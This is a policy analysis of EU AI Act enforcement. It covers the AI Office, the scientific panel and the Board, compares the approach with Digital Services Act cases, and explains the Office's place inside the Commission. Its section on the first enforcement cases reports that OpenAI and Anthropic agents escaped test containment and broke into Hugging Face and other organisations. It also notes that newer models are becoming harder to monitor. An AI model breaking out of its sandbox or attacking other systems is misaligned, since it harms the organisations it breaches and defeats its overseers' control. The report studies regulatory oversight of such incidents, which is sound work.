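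CCIA Europe also opposed giving complainants a say before the Commission closes proceedings. It thought the Commission should decide whether to close them on the evidence it has. By the same reasoning, the panel would not be entitled to be heard either.

Critics worry that the Office could suppress an alert. The Future of Life Institute wanted it to publish a summary of each decision on an alert, with trade secrets protected. ICCL wanted the Commission to publish the Office's decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons. It also wanted to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on those requests, because panel members are already bound to professional secrecy. The final regulation includes neither publication requirement and keeps the references to trade secrets.

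Publishing anonymised alerts would work less well than the Institute suggests. Few companies develop the most capable models, so readers could often guess which model had a newly discovered ability to attack water treatment plants. The Commission could avoid some of the harm by waiting to publish an alert until the provider had fixed the problem or the Office had found the alert mistaken.

The arguments for restraint are much weaker if the Office gives its reasons to the panel in private. Panel members must keep confidential information to themselves, so the Office could explain its decision without exposing the provider publicly, and it would still make the decision alone. Without an explanation, the members cannot tell whether their evidence was weak, the Office already knew about the problem, or it wanted to avoid a dispute with a powerful company. They also cannot learn what a better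 alert would need.

The Commission could require the Office to give reasons without amending the AI Act, by adding this duty to the 2025 regulation with the approval of the committee of member states. The Office could also start explaining its decisions to the panel voluntarily.

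## How did the three bodies act in the first enforcement cases?

The first enforcement cases under the AI Act concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office has demanded information from both. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, and the AI Board discussed recent AI incidents at one meeting. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, order or fine.

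| Date (2026) | Step | Who acted | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Report of the incident to the AI Office | OpenAI | Duty to report serious incidents (Article 55) |
| Late August | First requests for information | The Commission, through the AI Office | Article 91 |
| 9 October | Special meeting on loss of control | Scientific panel, with Commissioner Virkkunen | The panel's advisory tasks (Article 68) |
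| 14 October | Speech in Dublin about the requests | Virkkunen | None needed |
| After 9 October | Further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission, with questions from the panel | Article 91, and Article 68 for the panel's advice |
| 18 November | Discussion of AI capabilities and incidents | AI Board | The Board's advisory tasks (Article 66) |
| 23 November | Briefing on enforcement and planning of future work | Scientific panel | Article 68 |

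### The incidents and OpenAI's report

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI also told the AI Office. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason not to report.

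Herbosch, who is a member of the scientific panel, and Bastians argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report future ones. The claim about future incidents is plausible because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only certain kinds of harm, such as serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. If an agent escaped and only looked around another company's network, its developer might conclude that there was nothing to report.

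The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, but it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts in this period, as Bertuzzi reported, but OpenAI itself informed the Office.

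### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

Most of these companies probably had to answer questions only about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close dialogue with them.

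In its safety questions, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside testers, what they do with the testers' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

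Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In an interview reported on 12 October in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reports that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. So the Office tried cooperation first, as it had said it would, and turned to its formal powers within a month of receiving them.

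Nothing published suggests that the Board or the panel helped to prepare the August requests.

### How the panel influenced the later questions

The panel's influence is easier to see after 9 October, when it held a special meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, changes in how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

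According to Euronews, the experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. They worried that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

On 14 October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests. Euronews linked the requests to the two summer incidents, although Constantin notes that Virkkunen did not name either company in the speech.

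The Commission then sent both companies further requests that dealt directly with the incidents. Stanciuc dates them to October, and the European Commission confirms that the panel contributed questions to them after its special meeting. The Commission asked the companies

- about all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the incidents had affected the EU; and
- what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

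According to Uuk's summary of an article by the news service Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The requests therefore cover two of the panel's three subjects on 9 October, loss of control and monitoring. The public descriptions of the requests do not mention recursive self-improvement.

This overlap suggests that the panel had some influence but doesn't show how much. The Commission may have chosen the meeting's subjects because it already planned to ask about them. It has not published the requests or said which questions came from the panel, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts found something the Office had missed or only improved the wording.

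The panel also seems to have worked informally. The Commission calls these the AI Office's requests and does not mention a rapporteur, whom the panel would have needed to make a formal request of its own. The experts could influence the Office's requests by contributing questions, without organising a vote, but the Office did not have to explain leaving any out.

Experts who use the informal route may also not see the answers. The rules on the panel do not expressly give members access to replies to the Office's own requests, even if a member suggested the question. The Office could share the replies with experts it appoints to help, but the Commission hasn't said whether the Office has done so.

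At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on the subjects on which it needed scientific advice. Members could also propose topics. They spent the afternoon planning work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was still deciding what to work on nearly four months after enforcement began, which is unsurprising because its members had been in office for less than six months.

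### What the Board did

The Board met on 18 November, after the Commission had sent both rounds of requests. Members discussed recent AI incidents, but the Commission's summary does not mention the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic or any Board opinion on them.

The Advisory Forum had met two days earlier and received an update on the AI Office's enforcement activities, according to Uuk. The panel received one five days after the Board's meeting. The Office probably told the Board about its first cases too, since it would be odd to inform companies, campaigners and scientists but not the governments' representatives. The Commission's short summary may leave this out, or the Office may have covered the cases while discussing incidents.

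The Act gave the Board no formal role at this stage. The Board could still have urged the Commission, on its own initiative, to test the models or treat the companies leniently, but nothing on the public record shows that it did so or influenced the cases in any other way.

### What has followed so far

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers. This statement makes it unlikely that the Commission has quietly begun an evaluation or ordered either company to change anything. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

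A qualified alert is harder to rule out. No public source mentions one, but the panel's secretariat probably doesn't have to publish alerts. The panel may have seen little point in sending one, since the Office already knew about the incidents and was asking for the panel's help.

However, an alert would have had the clear advantage of giving governments a formal chance to comment on the requests through the Board.

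### Does the Act apply to models that are still being tested?

Whether the Commission can go further may depend on a legal dispute about testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

Euronews reports that legal experts dispute the Commission's power to investigate, because the incidents happened in tests before the models reached the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks nobody had agents escaping from tests in mind when the law was written, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an escape means the company has put the agent into service.

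An unnamed Commission official, by contrast, told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official considered Hugging Face such a case. The platform operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. If it relies on the official's argument, it needs evidence of effects in Europe, which may be why it asked both companies about them.

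The comparison makes sense as policy, but it fits the text of the Act poorly. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and OpenAI's failure to contain its model does not amount to supplying it to Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe that way.

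The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Virkkunen made a similar but broader point when she said that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). On this argument, the Commission would have to show that the company had done too little to assess or reduce the risks of developing a model, not that the model had entered the market by escaping.

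OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to it. "Development" might then refer only to how a company built a model that it later released. But the Commission could point out that companies must notify it when they learn that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk. They can learn this before release, so at least some duties seem to begin before release.

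The Commission's argument from Article 55 seems strong enough to justify asking questions, but may not be enough to justify a fine. A court would have to decide how a duty to manage the risks of development fits with a very broadly worded exemption for development. OpenAI's report to the AI Office does not settle this, because a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the Act covers it. Both companies have answered the requests, so neither has used the exemption to refuse altogether.

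Another difficulty is that both incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The providers' duties had applied for a year by then, so the Commission can probably still investigate what happened. But a fine would be easier to defend if it concerned something that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or a misleading answer to one of the requests.

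### The call for tougher enforcement

Some outsiders want the Commission to move faster. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have written an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the member states' heads of state or government. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell.

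According to Uuk, the letter argues that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026 as the latest models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks. It calls on the EU to follow the requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also asks the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Removing a model from the market now would be hard to justify, since the Commission is still reading the replies and the incidents involved models in testing. An evaluation would be easier to defend, because it would gather evidence about what the models can do. But given the testing dispute, the companies could object to giving the Commission access to an unreleased model, and evaluating a released one might reveal little about how another model escaped.

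The letter is more convincing on verification. It says that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about, for example, evaluation results and training compute. In its later requests, the Commission asked for all instances in which models had breached containment, but it would struggle to notice if a company left one out. Testing the company's models might not reveal an incident from the previous spring, and the Commission has no direct power to search a model provider's offices.

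The Office would have to rely on whistleblowers, on victims who noticed a break-in, or on the company's fear of a fine for misleading answers. A company might also not know about every incident, especially if its models are becoming harder to monitor, so it could answer honestly and still give the Commission an incomplete list.

The European Council cannot order the Commission to investigate or fine a company. But its members' governments help set the EU's budget, so they can help increase the AI Office's capacity. The Office's small safety unit may have to check the companies' replies, advise on a formal investigation and test models from other providers, all at the same time.

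## What does enforcement of the Digital Services Act show about this model?

The European Commission has supervised the largest online platforms in a similar way under the Digital Services Act (DSA) since August 2023. It makes the decisions itself, and a board of national regulators advises it. By early December 2026, the Commission had fined X, Temu and AliExpress, each between 19 and 28 months after opening the case. If the AI Office works at the same pace, it will open cases within months but take about two years to finish them.

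### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA regulates services that carry other people's content or goods, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Each member state has a regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises most of the platforms based there. The Commission directly supervises the platforms and search engines it has designated as very large. *The Commission takes the lead*, a review of the cases by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, notes that only the Commission can enforce these services' duties on systemic risk. Google, Meta and TikTok have their main EU base in Ireland, but the Irish regulator cannot rule on how well they manage these risks.

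At least once a year, very large platforms must assess their own systemic risks, including illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and threats to elections, public security or children. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), they must also reduce the risks they find, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. So the company makes the first judgment about which risks are serious, and the Commission decides whether it judged properly. Under the AI Act, providers of AI models with systemic risk also make the first judgment.

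The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission chairs without a vote. The Commission consults this board after sending its preliminary findings to a company. If the Commission then finds a breach of the systemic-risk duties, the company must submit an action plan to correct it. The board has one month to give an opinion on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

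### How the AI Act differs

| | DSA, very large services | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users | All providers, with extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Who decides? | The Commission | The Commission |
| Role of member states | Their board advises on preliminary findings and on action plans | The AI Board advises, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model |
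| Role of experts | No standing panel; the Commission uses its own scientists and contractors | A panel of up to 60 experts advises and can send qualified alerts |
| Independent audits | Every year | The Act requires none |
| Supervisory fee | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalties for delay | Yes | No |
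| Removal from the market | Only in extreme cases, with a court involved | The Commission can request it where "necessary and appropriate" |

The scientific panel is the AI Act's main addition to the DSA's enforcement model. Under the DSA, the Commission mostly gets expert help by requesting and paying for it. In 2025 it spent €5 million on advice from the EU's intellectual property office, €1 million on its own Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and about €3.5 million on outside contracts, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). None of these experts has a formal right, like the panel's, to warn the Commission and receive a decision within two weeks.

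But the DSA requires yearly audits of every very large platform, even if nobody suspects a problem. The AI Act has no such audits, and the scientific panel's members have to notice a danger before they can warn about it.

The lower maximum fine has mattered less than one might expect. The highest DSA fine so far is the €550 million imposed on AliExpress. Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine* compares it with the 2025 revenue of AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba, which was €122 billion. The fine was about 0.45 per cent of that turnover. A 3 per cent cap would have allowed €3.66 billion, more than six times as much.

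The AI Act's lack of daily penalties could be a bigger handicap. AliExpress can face penalties for each day it fails to carry out the Commission's decision, but an AI developer's fine would not automatically rise with each day of delay.

### Who pays for supervision?

Very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The fee depends on each service's number of users and cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide profit. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025. The previous round brought in €45 million, according to *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

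The Commission spent €42.6 million in 2025 on the tasks that the fee covers, about €15.6 million less than it had charged, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It recruited 80 people for the DSA that year, and the work covered by the fee took the equivalent of 138 full-time staff. The AI Office had 72 people in its compliance and safety teams in July 2026.

Including its other DSA work, the Commission spent €46.1 million in 2025. The Center for Future Generations estimated the AI Office's funding at almost exactly the same amount, but the AI Office also has to promote AI. Its requests for more staff also compete with everything else in the EU budget, whereas the Commission can raise the DSA fee when it expects supervision to cost more.

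The DSA's fee would suit AI developers poorly. A model can reach millions of people through other companies' products, so its developer's own user numbers may be a poor measure of the work needed to supervise it. Because the cap depends on profit, a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing, however powerful its models. A fee based on training compute or turnover would avoid both problems.

### Three fines in three years

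The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their duties began that August. It opened its first case, against X, on 18 December 2023, less than four months later. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed by the end of April 2024. The European Commission keeps a public log of these cases, from which one can work out how long they took:

| Case | Opening | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Days from opening to outcome |
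|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 574 |
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 858 |
| Meta, reporting and complaints | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 | Commitments, 30 November 2026 | 944 |

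The fine on X concerned transparency. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, that its advertising archive was not open enough, and that the company had obstructed researchers' access to its data.

Temu was the first company the Commission fined for poorly assessing systemic risk. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). AliExpress had also done too little to reduce the risk of illegal and unsafe goods. These cases were fairly easy in one respect, because a laboratory can test whether a toy is unsafe. The Commission has not yet fined a platform over a vaguer risk, such as damage to public debate,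 where it would have far more political discretion.

The Commission has not yet fined the biggest social networks under the Digital Services Act. It sent TikTok five sets of preliminary findings between May 2025 and November 2026, and it has sent Meta four since October 2025. The latest findings against Meta, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission issued them on 3 December 2026, 31 months after it opened the case, and Meta can still reply.

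TikTok and Meta have both settled some complaints by offering commitments. The Commission accepted a set from TikTok on the day it fined X. Meta promised to make it easier for users to report illegal content and to challenge decisions about their posts, and it has four months to do so, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

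Commitments do not always save time, as the Meta case took longer than any case that ended in a fine. The TikTok Lite case went quickly because the Commission announced on the first day that it intended to impose interim measures on the app, which rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and then made binding commitments. The AI Office may find this hard to repeat, because a provider could dispute its power to order interim measures.

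A case also continues after a fine. X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the blue checkmark and 90 to correct the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026, 222 days after the fine and almost 31 months after it opened the case. Temu's plan took 151 days.

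### What the courts have decided

Companies have challenged the fee, the fines and their designation as very large. The General Court, which hears such cases first, has ruled on the fee and on designations.

The Commission lost the fee case because it had used the wrong kind of legal act. It put its method for counting each service's users in an annex to each company's fee decision for 2023. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. Parliament and the Council would then have had a chance to object.

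The companies gained little in practice. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, and it kept the fee decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, to give the Commission time to replace them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* reports that the Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that it also appealed in TikTok's case. A judgment under appeal isn't final, so the appeals have delayed the start of the 12 months.

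A provider could use the judgments against the AI Office by arguing that the Commission should not have created interim measures in an implementing regulation, even if the measures are reasonable.

The Commission has won every judgment on designations so far. Peers records that Zalando lost in September 2025 and that Amazon also lost. Both have appealed to the Court of Justice. Amazon had at first persuaded a judge to suspend its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice reversed the suspension.

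In October 2026, the pornography site Stripchat lost its challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act. The Commission had withdrawn the designation the year before, but the company continued its case. The General Court accepted that it still had an interest in a ruling but rejected its arguments. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard among the issues. An AI developer could raise all of these if the Commission designated its model as posing systemic risk.

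The courts have not yet ruled on any of the fines. X has challenged its fine, and AliExpress told DW that it planned to appeal. Nobody knows yet how closely the courts will check the Commission's view of what a good risk assessment looks like. Their approach will matter for AI too, since the AI Act imposes a similar duty to assess risks.

### How fast might the AI Office be?

The AI Office has started at about the same speed as the DSA team. It sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, and it may open its first formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. But requests often do not lead to formal proceedings. The Commission sent more than 80 requests under the DSA in 2025 alone, but opened only 19 formal proceedings from 2023 to the end of 2025. Amazon had received three requests by July 2024, and the log shows no proceedings against it.

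If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long as it did with Temu, X or AliExpress, it would impose a fine between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2029. The scientific panel's first term ends in mid-2028, so some of the experts who suggested questions for the case could have left before the fine.

A lack of evidence does not explain all of the delay. In the X case, the Commission reached its preliminary findings after 207 days and then took another 511 to decide. The second stage was also longer in the Temu case, at 304 days compared with 270 for the first. During this stage, companies read the file and reply, and the Commission has to settle on a decision it can defend in court and, if the company is American, to the US government.

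Christoph thinks early DSA cases changed companies' behaviour well before any fine, because platforms saw that the Commission was willing to investigate. That is plausible, but the Commission says the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly reports, even though it had opened its case against the company in April 2024.

### Has political pressure worked?

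American pressure has not stopped the Commission from enforcing the Act. The Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) warned that the fine could renew tensions with Washington over free speech. The American government has since announced that it will join X's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Seven weeks after fining X, the Commission opened a new investigation into the company over sexual images people had made with its AI tool Grok, and it has continued its cases against Meta.

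It is harder to tell whether pressure has delayed decisions or reduced fines. X waited longer for a decision after its preliminary findings than the two Chinese companies did, and its fine was the smallest of the three. No other American company has been fined. The Commission could be treating American companies more carefully. But the X decision was also the first under a new law, and it concerned transparency, whereas the other two concerned dangerous goods. Three fines are too few to tell these explanations apart.

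### How much does the national board matter?

The DSA's board met nine times in 2025, including three extra meetings, whereas the AI Board meets about four times a year. The DSA board's eight working groups met 16 times in 2025. The Commission spent €0.48 million on the DSA board's activities, about 1 per cent of the costs that the fee covers.

The board's influence on individual cases is hard to see. The Commission's log lists requests, findings, fines and commitments, but no opinions from the board. The DSA does let governments comment at more useful times than the AI Act does, once there is evidence against a company and again when the company proposes a remedy. Under the AI Act, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board before it tests a model, when there may be little evidence to comment on.

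Consulting governments has not taken much time. Temu's action plan was due on 28 August 2026, and the Commission accepted it 59 days later, on 26 October. Those 59 days included the month for the board's opinion. Consulting the AI Board before a model's withdrawal would therefore probably add little time to a normal case.

### Where platforms are a poor guide to AI models

Platforms are easier to observe than AI models. Anyone can order a toy from Temu or see a scam advertisement on Facebook, and researchers have a legal right to some of the platforms' data. But a model's most dangerous abilities may appear only in tests by people with special access. Outsiders learned that models had escaped during testing in the summer of 2026 largely because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed it.

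Long investigations also do less damage when the harm builds up gradually. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the fine covered AliExpress's conduct until at least June 2025, 13 months before the decision. Some people will have bought unsafe goods in the meantime, but the company could still remove those goods from sale. If someone steals an AI model's weights during a two-year investigation, the developer cannot get them back. The developer may also replace the model before the case ends, whereas X and Facebook are still largely the services that the Commission began investigating.

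The two laws now overlap in the case of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI must comply with the DSA's stricter duties by the end of December. The Commission will then have yearly audits, daily penalties and higher fines for ChatGPT, which it lacks for the model underneath. But those duties concern risks from the service and its use in the EU, so they would probably not cover an unreleased model that breaks out of a test.

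## Why is the AI Office part of the Commission rather than a separate agency?

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, but the final Act placed the Office inside the Commission. The negotiating documents cite efficient use of resources as the reason and do not mention a legal obstacle. EU case law would still have limited what a separate agency could do. An agency could probably demand documents from AI companies and test their models, but it could hardly hold a power as loosely worded as the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market.

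Parliament and the Council create EU agencies by legislation, usually for one specialised job. Each agency has its own director and budget, and it can sign contracts and defend its decisions in court under its own name. The AI Office cannot do either under its own name, because legally it is the Commission.

### How the Office ended up inside the Commission

The Commission's original proposal, of 21 April 2021, did not include an AI Office or special rules for general-purpose models. National regulators would have enforced the law, and a board of their representatives would have advised the Commission. The Commission would have chaired that board and prepared its agenda. In December 2022 the EU governments adopted a position that also relied on national regulators and a board.

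Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed replacing the board with a more centralised AI Office, according to a Euractiv report reproduced by PYMNTS. The Office would have had its own staff and funding without quite being a full agency. It would have issued a binding decision within three months when national regulators disagreed about who was responsible for a case. The report adds that conservative members had resisted earlier ideas for an AI agency because of the cost.

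Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the proposed Office as an independent body based in Brussels. A management board would have appointed the Office's director and adopted its budget. Each national regulator would have had one vote on that board, and the Commission would have had a seat but no vote.

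The Office proposed in Parliament's text would have been more independent of the Commission than today's, but much weaker. The negotiators' draft had given it the power to make a binding decision, but this was reduced to mediating between regulators. The Office would have held regular talks with the developers of the most capable models and kept a record of large training runs, while national regulators imposed the fines. Parliament's text also mentioned creating an "AI agency" later if the Office proved insufficient.

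In autumn 2023, negotiators began to discuss the rules for the most capable AI models together with the question of who should supervise them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from 17 October, lists the two subjects as a single topic for the next round of talks. According to a second Council of the EU note with the same title (2023), from 28 November, they belonged together because the new rules for models would need more centralised enforcement, whereas national regulators could supervise AI systems.

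The November note proposed that the Commission host the AI Office, and the only reason it gave was that this "would ensure the most effective use of resources". Parliament would get an AI Office with real powers over models, and governments would keep national supervision of AI systems and the board that Parliament had wanted to replace.

As part of the Commission, the Office could start sooner than a separate agency could have. The EU institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission created the Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024. Six days later, the Commission told governments that there was a "clear need for reinforced governance at EU level", according to the Council of the EU's *Next steps for the AI Office* (2024). To set up an agency, Parliament and the Council would first have had to agree on its seat, budget and management,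 and the agency would then have had to hire a director and staff.

Money and speed therefore explain the choice fairly well. The Commission also had an obvious interest in keeping the new powers for itself. Legal doubts may have influenced the drafters without appearing in these notes, since EU lawyers know the case law on agencies. But some academics treated an agency as a real option. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared a Commission department, an agency and a combination of the two, and preferred the combination.

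In December 2025, when the Commission was seeking more powers for the AI Office, governments asked whether the Office would become an agency. The Commission replied, in slides circulated by the Council of the EU, that the new powers "do not require transition into an agency" and that it also enforces competition law itself. That is a good argument that the present arrangement is lawful, but it does not show that the law rules out an agency.

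### The Meroni doctrine

The case law known as the *Meroni* doctrine, after a 1958 judgment, limits the powers that EU institutions can hand to bodies the EU treaties do not provide for. It would apply to a separate AI agency. It does not restrict the AI Office, because the Office is currently part of the Commission, which the treaties do provide for.

Meroni was an Italian steel company. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal to subsidise imported scrap. The Community's executive, the High Authority, left the running of the scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. When Meroni refused to pay, the High Authority ordered it to pay the amount the two bodies had calculated.

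The Court of Justice annulled the order. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if it supervises their use and a court can check that use against objective criteria. But the institution may not delegate so much discretion that the other body in effect makes economic policy, because the treaty had given that responsibility to the High Authority. The Court annulled the order even though, as Simoncini (2025) recalls in *Eroding Meroni*, the High Authority had an observer with a veto on the two bodies' boards.

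*Romano* (1981) concerned a dispute over a worker's benefits. The Belgian authorities had to convert his Italian pension into Belgian francs, using an exchange rate chosen by a committee of national officials. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt "acts having the force of law", so the committee's decision did not bind the national courts. For decades, lawyers took this to mean that EU agencies could not adopt generally binding rules.

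The Court relaxed both limits in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency for financial markets. Parliament and the Council had empowered ESMA to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less, and their selling can speed up a market panic. Britain, then a member state, asked the Court to annul the power, arguing that ESMA had to make wide policy judgments to use it.

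The Court refused. ESMA could act only if national regulators had not adequately dealt with a threat to financial stability or to the orderly working of the markets. It had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lapsed after three months unless ESMA renewed it. The Court accepted that ESMA had some discretion, because judging such a threat takes a high degree of professional expertise and the law set conditions that a court could check. The Court did not apply *Romano*, because the treaties now expressly presuppose that agencies can adopt generally binding acts.

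The latest important judgment, *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (2024), concerns the sale of a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, decided to sell it to Banco Santander for one euro. Simoncini writes that the Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors lost their money and argued in court that the agency had really made the decision and the Commission had only rubber-stamped it.

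The General Court rejected this argument in 2022, holding that the agency had done the technical work and the Commission had been responsible for the discretionary parts. But it also let investors challenge the agency's decision directly. On appeal, the Court of Justice held that they could challenge only the Commission's approval, because the technical and discretionary parts were "inextricably linked" and the decision had legal effect only once the Commission had approved it.

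The Court also clarified that discretion is too wide to delegate when it concerns the fundamental issues of a policy area, which require balancing objectives that may conflict. The agency had stayed within this limit because the law tied its powers to objective criteria and conditions.

Simoncini thinks these two judgments leave agencies with two models. ESMA can ban short selling on its own if it meets the legal conditions, whereas the Single Resolution Board needs the Commission's approval. She criticises the Court for not explaining when each model applies. She also thinks the Court should stop separating technical from political tasks, because complex technical assessments often involve value judgments. She would let agencies use discretion wherever the legislature has already made the policy choices.

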